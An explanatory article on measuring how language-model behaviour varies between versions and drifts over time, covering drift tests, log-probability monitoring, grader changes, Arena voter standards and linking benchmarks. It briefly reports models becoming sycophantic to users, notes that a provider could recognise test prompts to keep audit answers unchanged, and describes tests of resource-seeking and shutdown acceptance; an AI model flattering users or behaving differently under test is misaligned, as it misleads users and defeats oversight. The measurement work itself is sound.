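In this audit, successive versions of one line differed by 8.0 points on average, and models of the same generation from different lines differed by 8.7. The previous version's score was therefore only slightly better than a same-generation rival's score as a guide to how a new version would do on these tests. Had the lines been much further apart, a model's line could still have helped predict its score despite changes of that size.

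In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) found a similar lack of steady progress in Meta's Llama. They gave a model a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and asked it to fill in another as that person. They repeated this for forty people per pair of questionnaires and checked whether the two questionnaires were correlated in the simulated answers as they are among real people.

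Of three Llama releases with 70 billion weights each, the newest, Llama 3.3, did worst on every measure. It got the direction of the correlation right for 10 of 14 pairs of questionnaires, while Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each got 13 right. Fourteen pairs are too few to establish that Llama 3.3 is really worse. Lee and Wang conclude only that people should check whether a newer release is better at this instead of assuming it is.

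### Siblings that agreed no more than rivals

Different sizes or variants of one release should be the most likely to behave alike, since the same company made them at about the same time. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) tested this in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, using a prediction written down in advance. They had models rank the sentences of web documents by importance, then compared which sentences each model put in its top fifth. They subtracted the overlap due only to favouring sentences of a certain length or position. A score of 0.2 means the remaining overlap was a fifth of the sentences chosen.

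They predicted that three variants of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Sol and Terra) would agree with each other at 0.250 or more, because models from the same company had produced the highest scores up to then. The median was 0.204, close to the 0.203 that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, had reached.

The shared name may still matter. GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 agreed unusually well for models from different companies, since the median for such pairs was 0.089. But many of those pairs included small or old models, and leading models tend to agree more with one another whoever made them. A fairer test would compare the three siblings with rivals of similar size and age, and in that comparison sharing a company may add little agreement.

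By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash had an agreement score of 0.289, the highest of all 153 pairs in the main study. GPT-5.4's agreement with itself was only 0.272 when it answered the same prompt twice. On this task, at least, switching between those two Gemini models changes the answers about as little as asking GPT-5.4 again.

### Score the version or track the line?

The results on conduct and on test scores are easier to compare as intraclass correlations, so the figures below are rough conversions from the published numbers. For the conduct study, each company counts as one line, which is accurate for Anthropic but may not be for others.

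| Behaviour | Approximate ICC |
|---|---|
| Six habits of holding or folding, first scenes | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Whether the model folds, first scenes | 0.15 |
| Whether the model folds, later scenes | 0.37 |
| The same, without the nursing scene | 0.18 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.18 |
| ToxiGen (recognising toxic text) | 0.09 |
| BBQ and CrowS-Pairs (social bias), XSTest (refusals) | 0 |

The estimates for the last three tests are below zero, which happens when the lines' averages are closer together than chance would usually make them. The test-score estimates are very imprecise because they are based on only four lines. For TruthfulQA, a conventional 95% interval runs from below 0 to almost 0.9, so the audit can't rule out strong similarity between versions of the same line on that test.

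Fan and colleagues argue that a score applies to only one version. They want developers to publish it with the exact version and test date, and to test again after any material change to the weights, size or training recipe. Vega-Barbas and colleagues likewise advise measuring a model rather than inferring its behaviour from its label. Parikh can run a model through a whole set of conversations for a few dollars or less, so the cost of a new test, probably the strongest reason to reuse an old score, is a weak one.

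Parikh's case for following lines is compatible with this, because it also involves testing every release. The disagreement is about whether the results for successive versions, taken together, reveal anything about the line as a whole. They seem to do so for manner under pressure. Someone who has seen ten Claude models name the user's feelings has learned something about how Anthropic trains its models, and can reasonably look for the same habit in the next one.

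This may be because a company reuses its guidelines on how an assistant should talk, along with some of the training data used to teach them, while test scores also depend on the model's size and everything else that changes between versions. None of these studies tested this explanation. The differences in the table could also come from the choice of models, since the conduct study included many large commercial models and the audit included only small open ones. The comparison between folding and manner in the first scenes used the same models and conversations for both, so it avoids this problem.

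A company moving its customer-service bot from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could use these results to decide where to test most. The bot will probably sound much the same, so a short check of its tone should be enough. It is less certain to keep refusing a refund when a customer begs for the fourth time, so the company should test many such conversations before it switches.

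## How can one tell that the model behind an unchanged name has changed?

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and rolled the update back within four days. The name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that users couldn't tell which version they had, and that researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

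OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. According to the company's May 2025 review, results from its standard evaluations and from a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically tracked sycophancy.

Users noticed this change because it was large and irritating. Smaller changes are hard to notice in ordinary use. Outsiders can't inspect the weights, so they can only compare replies from different dates. Those replies vary somewhat even if the model is the same. A drift test estimates this normal variation and checks whether the observed difference exceeds it.

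### A drift test, step by step

Suppose a tester suspects that the model behind an alias flatters users more in November than it did in October. The test starts with a fixed set of prompts, say 200, and fixed serving settings, including the reasoning mode, maximum reply length and host. Web search should be off, and the right answers shouldn't depend on the news, because news could change the replies even if the model stayed the same.

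For the null test, the tester collects two batches of replies on the same October day, with five replies per prompt in each, and compares them. The same model presumably wrote both, so any difference between them is noise. If the model flatters in 15.0% of the replies in one batch and 16.2% in the other, a difference of about one percentage point between dates is little evidence that the model has changed.

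In November the tester collects a third batch, and the rate is 19%. A permutation test estimates how often chance would produce a gap as large as the one between this batch and the first October batch. The tester pools the 1,000 replies from each, randomly shuffles their dates, and calculates the difference in rate between the two shuffled groups. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of differences at least as large as the real one. The p-value here would be about 0.02 if the replies were independent. Replies to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so shuffling the dates separately within each prompt is better.

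A null test on a single day misses some of the ordinary variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a model's internal probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, because providers process requests in batches and spread them over different machines. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran the same unmodified model on different server instances and got readings up to about 3 percentage points apart. A gap of 4 points between October and November is therefore much weaker evidence of a change than the p-value suggests. The tester should repeat the October test on several days and compare the gap between months with the spread between days.

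Another problem is that frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, someone who tests an unchanged model every day for a month has a 79% chance of at least one. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of thirty tests would need a p-value below 0.0017. This makes real changes harder to detect and requires the tester to decide in advance how many tests to run.

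*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes open-ended monitoring with e-values, which work like winnings from a bet. The tester starts with one dollar and bets every day that the model has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. If the model is unchanged, the chance of ever reaching twenty dollars is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. The tester can therefore check the results every day and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

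Finally, the tester can look for sudden changes in the results at known dates. If the provider announced an update on 3 November, the tester needs only one statistical test to compare the days before and after. A jump at a date chosen by looking at the graph is much weaker evidence, because a noisy graph of an unchanged model will usually have a jump somewhere.

### Cheaper signals

Collecting thousands of replies costs money, so Chauvin and colleagues monitor a single token instead. Some APIs return the logarithms of the model's highest next-token probabilities. They repeatedly send the one-letter prompt "x" and average the log probability of each candidate for the first token of the reply. They then take the mean absolute difference between the averages from two dates and run a permutation test on it. This is efficient because the probabilities contain far more information than a sampled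 token. Detecting a rise in a token's probability from 40% to 42% would take thousands of sampled replies.

In trials on five small open models, the method could detect changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (a model as served by a particular provider) for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be especially stable because anyone can download the weights. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered an alarm. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't answer and two declined to give details, so nobody outside the providers knows how many of the alarms were false.

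The method also works only with providers that return log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. A change in the first token after "x" may not matter to any user. One of the flagged changes was probably just a superficial difference in how the software writes out tokens, since the probabilities themselves hadn't changed. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using the method as an alarm that prompts a fuller investigation, which seems right.

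OpenAI sends each reply with a code, called the system fingerprint, that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026, using the same prompt and account throughout. Even the dated snapshots returned between 37 and 163 different codes each, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a model's replies.

This makes the code useless for confirming that a model is the same as last month. But a changed code doesn't show that a snapshot behaves differently, since the code could also change when a request goes to another machine. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 codes in those two months, while Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in the same snapshot over the second half of 2025. The codes do give some evidence of which snapshot an alias points to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its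 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which fits OpenAI's documentation of the alias. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of drift. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks, including two kinds of maths problem, sensitive questions, opinion surveys, writing code and a medical licensing exam.

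One task asked whether a number is prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The average length of GPT-4's answers fell from 638 characters to 4 because the June version ignored the instruction and mostly just answered "No".

These figures come from the final version of the paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. The first version, from July 2023, used only primes and reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse. The breakdown in the final version shows that the June snapshot called almost every number composite, so it was right about nearly all the composites and about 2.4% of the primes.

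Soon after the first version appeared, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that it showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model can have a capability without using it on a particular prompt, and further training can easily change which prompts bring it out. A test that uses only prime numbers also can't distinguish a model that works out the answer from one that always says "prime".

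The final version partly answers the second point, since a model that always said "prime" would have scored 50% on the balanced set, well below GPT-4's 84% in March. Chen and colleagues also read the March snapshot's reasoning for eight numbers and found it mostly sound, with the right conclusion for seven. The first point still stands, because the March snapshot scored only 59.6% without the instruction to reason, so much of its success depended on writing out the steps. The June snapshot didn't write them out, and the experiment can't show how well it would have done with a prompt that got it to do so.

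GPT-3.5's improvement raises the same doubt. In March it tended to answer "No" first and reason afterwards. Sometimes the reasoning correctly concluded that the number was prime, but the first answer counted, so the model got no credit. By June it mostly reasoned first. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from this change in order.

The same prompt still produced very different answers three months later, which is a serious problem for anyone whose software relies on that prompt. In the other maths task, which asked the models to count "happy numbers" (numbers defined by a property of their digits), 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between March and June. Noise can hardly explain that, because when Chen and colleagues asked the same version twice, its answers differed in only 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, as Kaplan notes.

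OpenAI offered the two snapshots under different names, so Chen and colleagues could compare them without having to detect a hidden change. Their results show what could happen to someone who used an alias while OpenAI moved it from one snapshot to the other. Detecting such a move from outside requires measurements at many dates.

### Daily questions during an election

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) asked twelve models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. Some questions, such as those about a candidate's voting record before 2024, had answers that shouldn't depend on the campaign. Most of the models had no internet access, so news couldn't affect their answers.

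The researchers used an embedding model to measure how far each answer was from the average answer to that question over the whole period. This distance changed suddenly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October change appears only for GPT-4o and coincides with OpenAI moving the alias from the May snapshot to the August one. This is good evidence that the method can detect a real update.

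Cen and colleagues found no clear cause for the other two. The September 3 step is especially odd because it appears at once in several Claude and GPT models, which come from rival companies, and the study used dated snapshots of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the same day, the study switched to a different model from a third company, Perplexity. That may be a coincidence, but the testers' own software is worth checking for a change. Running an unchanged model on their own computer would have helped to settle this.

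When asked to predict how men and women would vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined both before and after 3 September, but afterwards it tended to begin with an apology, a small change in wording that a voter would hardly have noticed. A statistically clear shift can therefore be unimportant, and testers need to read some of the replies to judge whether it matters.

The method can also miss a change. If a model changes once, exactly halfway through the study, its answers before and after are about equally far from the overall average, so the graph stays nearly flat. In this study the halfway point was in mid-September. Comparing each day with the first week instead would avoid the problem.

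*Changing Tunes* found a slower kind of drift. It asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on twelve political topics each week for 36 weeks. The answers mostly stayed neutral but moved slightly to the right, and the models hedged more over time. These shifts often coincided with new releases, so at least part of the drift probably comes from one version replacing another rather than from changes within a version.

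### A month of presidential judgments

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) tested five chatbots through their consumer apps: Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings, and a chatbot from the French company Mistral. Twice a day for thirty days in September and October 2026, each chatbot scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. The two daily runs serve as a null test.

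| Comparison | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 |

For most of the chatbots, scores differed less after 25 days than they did between one chatbot and another. The first two rows leave out Mistral's chatbot, which differed from itself by 0.55 on the same day and by about 1.0 after 25 days. The last row leaves out the comparison between the two Opus settings, which differed by only 0.38.

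However, using the same-day difference as the baseline would overestimate the drift. Both runs on a given day listed the actions in the same order, but the order changed from one day to the next. For every chatbot, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes this mostly to the new order, because one more day of news should hardly affect a judgment about an old policy. Excluding Mistral, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap between runs widened from one day to 25.

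Three sudden changes are not visible in these averages. Mistral moved the account to a new version of its app on 27 September. The chatbot's average confidence in its scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and its comments became almost three times as long. At first, a user would have seen only a new name for the private chat mode. A day later, the separate option for extended thinking disappeared.

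Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as the date its knowledge ended, but on six days in September it gave August 2026. On those days its comments were also 16% longer, and it gave lower scores to the proposed reforms in a second part of the study. Experiments with false identities showed that a model's statements about itself are poor evidence of what is running, but here the stated date changed on the same days as the other answers, and both returned to normal for one day in the middle. Vasilyev suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

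The third change affected Opus 5. On five days in the week before Opus 5.5 came out, its scores were much more neutral at both effort settings, and they returned to normal on the release date. Vasilyev picked out those five days by looking at the data, so testing them against the rest would exaggerate the evidence. He instead compared all the days before the release with all the days after it. Of twelve measures, eleven differed at the 5% level, and nine would still differ after a Bonferroni correction.

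Even that may be too generous, because shuffling single days assumes that each day is independent of the ones around it. If neighbouring days are similar, the thirty days amount to fewer than thirty independent observations. Still, noise seems unlikely to push both settings towards neutral on the same days.

### How small a change can a test detect?

Kaplan's October 2026 study is about the precision of such tests. It used 30 questions on whether a model turns down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task needs, and 30 on whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question came in six wordings. The study also used 35 plainly harmful requests that a model should refuse. A separate language model classified the replies.

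For the null test, 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice. On the questions about resources and influence, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the 5% expected by chance. It excluded zero in one comparison on one of the other two question sets and in none on the other.

Kaplan then calculated the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of results to reach that threshold.

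For the questions about resources and influence, the smallest detectable change ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points. It was smallest for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, which varied little because it gave the desired answer about 95% of the time. For the harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. A test that small would probably miss a fall in refusals from 90% to 80%, and the tester might report no change. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

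Changes in rare behaviour are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. This is a good reason to report, when a test finds no change, how large a change it could have missed.

To check that the test could detect a real change, Kaplan trained the models further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With 75% harmful advice and reasoning off, Qwen gave the desired answer on resources and influence 30 points less often than after training on correct advice alone. With reasoning on, the difference was about 1 point, well within the noise. Someone who monitored only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed a large change in the model, so it makes sense to test both settings where the provider allows it.

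The study covered two small open models that Kaplan changed on purpose. It didn't test closed models or updates by providers, so nobody knows yet whether the same precision is possible for a model like ChatGPT. An audit that Kaplan cites shows why such a test is needed. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

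### What outside tests can't establish

A drift test can provide strong evidence that replies have changed, but it can't show why. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines the null hypothesis as the model having the same parameters at both dates, but a tester sees only the API's output. The same difference in replies could come from further training, a new system prompt or a compressed copy of the model that is cheaper to run. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that compares an API with a copy of the model the provider claims to serve. This test also responds to any of these changes without identifying which one occurred.

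Comparisons can narrow down the causes. If an alias changes while the dated snapshot it used to match stays the same, the provider has probably pointed the alias at another version. If both change on the same day, a change in the surrounding software is more likely. Vasilyev could infer that something both effort settings shared caused the Opus 5 episode. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 hadn't changed, but the weights, the safety filters or something unpublished could have, and the cause remains unknown.

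Testers also can't prove from outside that a model hasn't changed. A test covers a limited number of prompts, and the behaviour may have changed on others. In principle, a provider could even recognise the test prompts and keep the answers to them the same. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no test based on prompts can defeat a provider who has prepared for it. Testers can make their tests harder to recognise by varying their accounts and disguising their prompts as ordinary use.

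Alternatively, the provider could supply proof. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a system in which the model runs inside protected hardware that signs each reply together with a record of the weights and settings. Any change to either would alter the record, so an auditor could check that the public is getting the model the auditor tested. The system would require special hardware and the provider's cooperation, and the auditor would have to trust the provider to set it up honestly.

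## How can measurements from different dates be compared?

A drift test covers a few weeks or months, so the tester can keep the prompts, the grader and the settings the same throughout. Someone who wants to know whether Claude has become more sycophantic since 2023 usually can't, because testers end up replacing almost every part of the measurement over several years. Each replacement can change the results, so a series of measurements can mislead even if each one was sound.

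### What changes besides the model

A published test can become less reliable over time because its questions and expected answers can end up in the training data of later models. Dietz and colleagues suggest checking for this with new questions of the same kind, because a model that does much worse on those has probably memorised the old ones. A model trained on a published sycophancy test might hold its position on those prompts but give in on others. Testers therefore write new prompts from time to time, but then a lower rate of sycophancy could come from either the new model version or the new prompts.

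Automated graders change too, and two good graders can disagree badly on one type of reply. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score chatbots' answers to political questions from 0 to 10. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.92 across all answers, but only 0.40 for a question about whether people should have free access to guns. Chatbots often answered this question with a single word. GPT-5.5 always gave a bare "Yes" a 0 and almost always gave a bare "No" a 6, while Opus 4.8 gave both a 5. If a researcher used GPT-5.5 one year and Opus 4.8 the next, every bare "Yes" would seem to move from an extreme position to the middle.

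Dietz and colleagues describe two further problems with replacing a grader. Models tend to rate text written by their own model family more highly, so a new grader may favour a different line. Researchers also tend to check a grader against people's judgments of older systems, which is weak evidence of how well it will grade newer ones.

Retirement can force testers to switch models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists GPT-5 and o3 as leaving OpenAI's API on 11 December 2026, and the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots in January 2027. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so a researcher will notice. Google planned instead to send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to newer models from 1 December. A script that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its grader would then keep running with a different model doing the grading.

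### Voters who became harder to please

Human judges can change as well. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors write a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote. They can prefer either reply, call it a tie or say that both are bad, and they learn the models' names only afterwards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used the site's records to find out whether verdicts on the same models change over time. (This isn't the Chen who compared the ChatGPT snapshots of March and June 2023.)

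The analysis included only votes on pairs of models that shouldn't have changed, either dated snapshots or models with published weights. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. It compared each vote with earlier and later votes on the same pair, so better models arriving on the site couldn't directly affect the result.

The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), a large increase relative to the average share of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least fifty votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

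Voters still mostly agreed about which model was better. When they picked one of the two replies, they picked the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time, and in 2024 this share had no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). The share fell by up to 9 points during 2023, but only 8% of the votes date from that year, and the early votes cover few models.

The site's overall figures hide all this. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet "Both are bad" made up a similar share of all votes in both months, 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

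Harder prompts could also produce more "both are bad" votes. The records omit the text of the prompts but label each one by language, difficulty and whether it involves code or maths. Holding these labels constant lowers the trend only slightly, to 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts, the trend is 1.30. Providers may also have changed the serving settings of a fixed snapshot, which would often alter the length of its replies. For pairs in which both models' replies stayed about the same length, the trend is 1.16.

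The pool of voters also changed, so the share of "both are bad" votes could rise without anyone becoming harsher, for example if enthusiasts came first and sceptics later. Chen and colleagues therefore followed 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month, and found that the share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter. When they compared votes by the same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, although this estimate rests on only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68. People who joined later were also harsher from the start. Their first vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later that they joined.

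The researchers conclude that people raised their standards as chatbots in general improved. Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote, which suggests that expectations rise slowly.

This is probably right, but the tests within voters rule out only a change in who votes, not a change in what people ask. Someone who has used chatbots for a year may well ask harder questions, in ways the labels don't capture. Comparing verdicts on identical prompts would be the best check, but the records don't allow it. On prompts marked as common, the trend was 1.61 points, but with a standard error of 0.96 it could easily be zero.

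The records also identify voters by network address, so a whole office may be counted as one voter. The records can't show whether people demanded more of a reply or just noticed more of its mistakes. Because the models on the site improved at an almost constant rate, anything else that grew steadily over those months could explain the trend equally well. The data end in August 2024 and cover people who enjoy comparing chatbots, so the rate of 1.71 points shouldn't be applied to other judges or later years.

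### Frozen references

Most of the shift was common to all the models, so testers can correct for it using a frozen reference, a model known to be unchanged that they measure again at each date. If its rate moves, something other than the model has changed, and testers can subtract the movement from the results of the models they are studying.

Chen and colleagues tested this on eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they used only pairs without that model to estimate how much harsher the verdicts were in each month. They then subtracted these monthly shifts from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month across the eighteen models, and the rise was significant for seventeen of them. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Since frozen models should not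 change, the correction removed about 86% of a false trend. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

The correction assumes that whatever changed affects the references and the other models equally. If people started asking for long computer programs, which a newer model can write but the references can't, the references would get more bad verdicts. Subtracting that rise from the newer model's results would make it look as if the newer model had improved. A reference that almost never or almost always shows the behaviour is also little use, because its rate can hardly change.

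Chen and colleagues suggest using a fixed set of prompts with saved replies as a stricter reference. Automated graders can score these replies cheaply, so before switching graders, a tester can have the old and new ones score the same few hundred replies and compare the results. This would have revealed the disagreement about one-word answers in Timoneda's data.

Relative judgments may help too. A tester could ask which of two replies is more flattering, one of them from a reference, instead of asking whether a single reply is flattering. On Arena, relative judgments were more reliable than absolute ones, at least in 2024, but nobody has shown that this holds for flattery.

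Testers should still publish the uncorrected figures, because a company that wants to know whether users are satisfied needs their current judgments, which reflect any rise in their expectations.

Reference models on a provider's servers can't be kept forever either. One of the longest-running models in the Arena data is a GPT-4 snapshot from June 2023. OpenAI planned to shut down its legacy GPT-4 snapshots on 23 October 2026, according to AI Central's newsletter *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026). A model with published weights is safer because testers can keep a copy and run it themselves with the same software each time.

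### Linking old prompts to new ones

When testers replace their prompts, they can run one version on both sets and use it to link the two. Suppose they measure how often three versions of a line flatter users:

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 20% | not tested |
| Version 2 | 15% | 30% |
| Version 3 | not tested | 24% |

The latest flattery results for the three versions, in order, are 20%, 30% and 24%. They aren't comparable, because version 2's results show that the new prompts draw out more flattery. The testers need to estimate what version 3 would have scored on the old prompts, which they can do in at least three ways.

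On the new prompts, version 2 flatters 30% of the time and version 3 flatters 24% of the time. On the old prompts, version 2's rate was 15%. One way to estimate version 3's rate on the old prompts is to use the ratio between the versions. Version 3 flatters 0.8 times as often as version 2 on the new prompts, and 0.8 times 15% is 12%. Another way is to use the difference, which is 6 percentage points, giving an estimate of 9%.

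The third way uses odds, which are the rate divided by one minus the rate. On the new prompts, version 3's odds are 0.24/0.76, or 0.316, and version 2's are 0.429, so version 3's odds are 0.737 times version 2's. On the old prompts, version 2's odds are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. Multiplying this by 0.737 gives odds of 0.130 for version 3, or a rate of about 11.5%. Statisticians usually work with the logarithms of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition.

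Version 3 flatters less than version 2 by all three methods, but the estimated fall is 3 points using ratios, 6 using differences and 3.5 using log-odds. The estimates differ because each method makes a different assumption about how the new prompts change the rate. The ratio method assumes that they double every version's rate, the difference method that they add 15 points to it, and the log-odds method that they multiply every version's odds by 2.43. Version 2 fits all three assumptions exactly, so these data can't show which is right.

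Running a second version on both sets of prompts could help choose between the methods. If version 1 is still available, it could be run on the new prompts, where the methods predict a score of 40%, 35% or about 38%. Reliably telling 40% from 35% would take more than 700 independent replies, and telling 40% from 38% would take several thousand, even if all the other rates were known exactly.

The log-odds method never gives an impossible score, but the difference method can. If version 3 had scored 12% on the new prompts, the difference method would have put it at −3% on the old ones. This is a reason to prefer log-odds by default, but it doesn't show that real prompts behave as the log-odds method assumes.

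All three methods also assume that both sets of prompts measure the same behaviour. If the old prompts were about film trivia and the new ones about medication, version 3 might flatter less about medication and more about films. No formula can correct for that, so testers should keep the new prompts as similar to the old ones as possible.

Errors also build up as a series gains links. If each rate in the example comes from 1,000 independent replies, the standard error of the log-odds estimate for version 3 is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.0 for testing it directly on the old prompts. After ten similar links, the standard error would be nearly 4 points, on a rate of only 11.5%. Keeping some of the old prompts in every new set, or testing one frozen reference on every set, avoids the long chain.

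### Epoch's common scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link many tests at once. The research organisation Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks how capable AI models are. Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability on that benchmark.

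Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A model does not need a score on every benchmark, but the benchmarks must have models in common, so the researchers left out any model with three scores or fewer. The scale is arbitrary, since adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers fixed it by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

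If two sets of prompts have the same slope, the equation gives the same answer as the log-odds method above. If the slopes differ, the answer can change a lot. In the example, version 3 would score 13.2% on the old prompts if their slope were half that of the new prompts, and 8.7% if it were double. That range is wider than the spread of answers from the three simple methods. Estimating the slopes requires testing several versions on both sets.

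A single scale works fairly well for capabilities because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for 81% of the variation on average. But Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. An analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension, called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and maths.

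A single scale seems much less suitable for behaviour. There is little reason to expect a model that refuses more dangerous requests to flatter less, and a number that combined the two would be hard to interpret. Even a scale for "giving in to users" might be too broad. In Parikh's conversations, the recent GPT models all apologised to the nursing student for warning her about dropping out, so they would look firmer on a scale that omitted her conversation.

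The method could still work for a narrowly defined behaviour, such as dropping a correct arithmetic answer when the user objects. Testers would have to check whether the versions of one line all score higher than predicted on the same prompts. Such a pattern would suggest that the line has a tendency the common scale doesn't measure.

Two weaknesses of Epoch's method would also affect measurements of behaviour. Splitting one benchmark into two roughly doubles its influence, so including two similar flattery tests would count flattery twice. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. A set of prompts on which almost every version scores close to 0% would be similarly hard to place on a scale of behaviour.

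### Release date, test date and age

Suppose a research group tests every new Claude on the day it comes out, and the measured rate of flattery rises by 6 points a year. Newer versions may flatter more, or graders may have become quicker to call something flattery, in which case an old version would also get a higher rate if tested today. The group can't tell which, because it tested each version only on its release date.

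Testing old versions again helps, but it brings in a third variable, the age of the version when tested. The three are tied together:

test date = release date + age

Let the measured rate rise by r points for each year later that a version is released, t points for each year later that it is tested, and a points for each year of its age when tested. Tests on the day of release show only that r + t = 6. If the group also retests one frozen version every year and its rate rises by 4 points a year, then t + a = 4. Together, the two equations give r = 2 + a.

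If age has no effect (a is 0), the flattery rate rises by 2 points for each later year of release, and the other 4 points come from the measurement. But if a is 1, then r is 3 and t is 3. More tests of the same kind can't show which values are right, because raising r and a by the same amount and lowering t by that amount leaves every predicted rate unchanged. Demographers have the same problem separating the effects of age, year of birth and year of survey. The problem only affects steady trends, so a sudden jump in every version's results on the day a new grader starts is still easy to recognise.

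Model testers have an easier problem than demographers because fixed weights don't age, so they can often reasonably assume that a is zero. But a version whose knowledge ends in 2024 will get more questions about current events wrong each year, which would lower its score on a test of truthfulness. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing questions whose answers don't change. Anthropic also warns that deprecated models, which still run but have a retirement date, are likely to be less reliable than active ones.

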